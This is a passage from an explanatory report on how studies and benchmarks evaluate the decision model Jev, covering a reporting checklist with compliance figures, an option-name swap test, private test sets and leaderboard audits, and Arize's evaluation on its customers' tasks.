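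Several papers reported that Jev matched stronger models, often on tests too easy to show a difference. In one such test, Jev and the models compared with it all passed 63 of 63 checks. A model with a true error rate of 4.6% would have a 5% chance of passing all 63. On harder tests, Jev trailed the best text-writing models by 5.8 percentage points on contracts and 14.6 on judging other models' answers.

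The savings in time and money were often large but depended on the workload. One research group found Jev about 70% cheaper than DeepSeek in one study and 1.7 times as expensive in another. In the first study, Jev's speed advantage shrank to less than a millisecond once the system stored the answers to repeated requests.

Deferral worked well in some studies and badly in others. When Jev judged pairs of answers and passed uncertain cases to GPT-6, the combination scored 92.5 at 57% of the cost of using GPT-6 alone, which scored 93.1. In the crash study, people had to review only 0.8% of flagged records to reach 90% precision overall, but up to 72% for some variables, so an average over many questions can be a poor guide to any one of them.

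Tang and Zheng used the problems they found to write a checklist of 14 things that a study should report. They scored the papers on nine of these items, counting only the papers to which each item applied. The table leaves out cases they couldn't determine.

| What to report | Papers that complied |
|---|---|
| Comparison with an ordinary model's label probabilities | 5 of 26 |
| Comparison with a cheap text-writing model that defers, if the decision model defers to another model | 1 of 5 |
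| Comparison with a model trained for the task, if there are enough labels | 7 of 13 |
| How widely models' scores differ on the test | not scored |
| Whether individual decisions survive repetition, reordering or rewording | 17 of 26 |
| Whether changing the options' names changes the decision | 1 of 27 |
| Where the texts and correct answers came from | not scored |
| Exact model version and date | not scored |
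| Confidence intervals or significance tests | 15 of 27 |
| Choices made after seeing the results | not scored |
| Calibration, if the study relies on the probabilities | 13 of 17 |
| Accuracy of the most confident answers, for each task | not scored |
| Thresholds set without using the test data | 7 of 7 |
| Speed with and without stored answers | 3 of 20 |

Swapping the option names is an easy way to test whether a model follows the definitions it is given, but only one study has done it. That study attached the name "yes" to the definition of no, and the reverse. Jev's AUC, a measure of how well it separates the two classes, fell from 0.815 to 0.581, where 0.5 is chance. Jev was partly following the names instead of the definitions, which could harm a company whose category names don't mean quite what they seem to.

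Choices made after seeing the results can also make a model look better than it is. One researcher raised the correlation between Jev's video-quality scores and human ratings from 0.576 to 0.797 by repeatedly redesigning the inputs. Some of that gain may be real, but the researcher needed new videos to find out how much.

The checklist is a good guide to whether a result is sound, but a weaker guide to whether it is relevant. It has no item for the number of options, the length of the texts or the consequences of errors, so a study could meet all 14 items and still be of no use to a particular user. Tang and Zheng come closest to filling this gap, because their shorter list of minimum requirements includes testing any fixed threshold on a new workload or fallback model.

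The compliance figures come from papers that all appeared within nine days of Jev's release, and almost all the tests of Jev used the same version. Tang and Zheng used language models to help extract the data, then checked every number in their tables and findings against the papers.

### Tests that nobody else can see

Developers can train on public questions or choose whichever version of their model does best on them. Keeping the questions private makes this harder, but then buyers can't check them for wrong answers, odd wording or an unrealistic mix of cases.

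The Jev Decision Index, an unofficial leaderboard on Hugging Face (a website for sharing AI models), relies heavily on private tests. The Stochastic Parrot's *Jev Decision Index* (2026), an audit written by an AI model, recalculated the leaderboard's scores in October. At the time, the leaderboard ranked Jev and 173 open imitations of it. Public benchmarks made up 20% of the full score, private tests of the same skills 50%, and private tasks from new fields 30%. Only the maintainers could run the private tests, so the audit could check the arithmetic but not those tests' questions.

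Adding the private tests moved some models in the ranking but left the overall order mostly unchanged. The rank correlation between the public and full scores was 0.979, and the same model ranked first on both. The full score includes the public one, but that overlap alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.24 if the public and private scores were unrelated and equally spread out.

The median model moved six places between the public-test ranking and the overall ranking, and 52 models moved at least ten. Three of the top ten models on public tests were not in the top ten overall. Public tests were enough to separate good models from bad ones, but not to choose among the best.

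Jev rose from 20th place on the public tests to 13th on the full score. Some of the imitators may have tuned their models to the public tests, or the private tasks may suit Jev better. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the private tasks.

A private test may not stay private, either, because testing a model that runs on a company's servers requires sending the questions to that company. TypeSafe distrusted other providers' data policies, so when it published results from its private test set, it compared Jev only with downloadable models. (It also warned that the test was probably biased towards its own models.) Artificial Analysis sends the documents in AA-Paperclip to every company whose hosted model it tests, so their secrecy depends on those companies' policies.

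A tester can describe private questions without revealing them. If the tester published the number of options, the typical length, the share of each class and the source of the answers, a buyer could fill in most of the table about résumés. Benchmark Heaven at least breaks down JevBench's 534 decisions by difficulty, into 72 easy, 96 standard, 146 judging and 220 hard (41%). It also publishes its scoring rules, its testing software and the public part of its tasks, so a buyer who thinks the share of hard questions is too high can see what they look like.

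### Arize's test on its own tasks

A company that builds a test from its own work can inspect every question and keep the test private. In October 2026, Arize, which sells software for monitoring and evaluating AI systems, compared eight decision models on tasks that its customers face. Bennett (2026), in *Decision model benchmark*, describes the three parts of the test:

- detecting claims in an AI model's answer that the source documents don't support, using the public data set RAGTruth
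- evaluating AI models' outputs with Phoenix, Arize's own software
- choosing which tool or skill an agent should use

These tasks are much closer to what Arize's customers do than exam questions or invoices would be. The leading models had similar accuracy but differed in speed, cost, deployment options and sensitivity to wording. When Bennett asked a question "the wrong way", most of the models changed their answers. This sensitivity may matter more than a small difference in accuracy to a company that writes its own evaluation questions.

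Arize benefits if decision models look useful, because its products can use them as judges, but it has less reason than a model developer to favour a particular model. RAGTruth is public, so some developers may have trained on it. Bennett presents the comparison as a knockout tournament, which is a poor way to choose among similar models. If the best of eight models had a 60% chance of winning each of three rounds, it would win the tournament only 22% of the time. A buyer should look at the full results for each task instead.

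Another company could apply Arize's approach to its own tasks, and it might not need many labels. Suppose it runs two models on 300 yes-or-no questions about its tickets, and they disagree on 30. The other 270 answers can't affect which model is more accurate, so a person needs to label only those 30. If one model is right on 21 of them and the other on 9, the first is more accurate by 12 out of 300, or four percentage points. A split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time if the models were equally good. To measure calibration or choose a threshold, the company would also have to label a random sample of the questions on which the models agree, because both can be confidently wrong about the same ticket.
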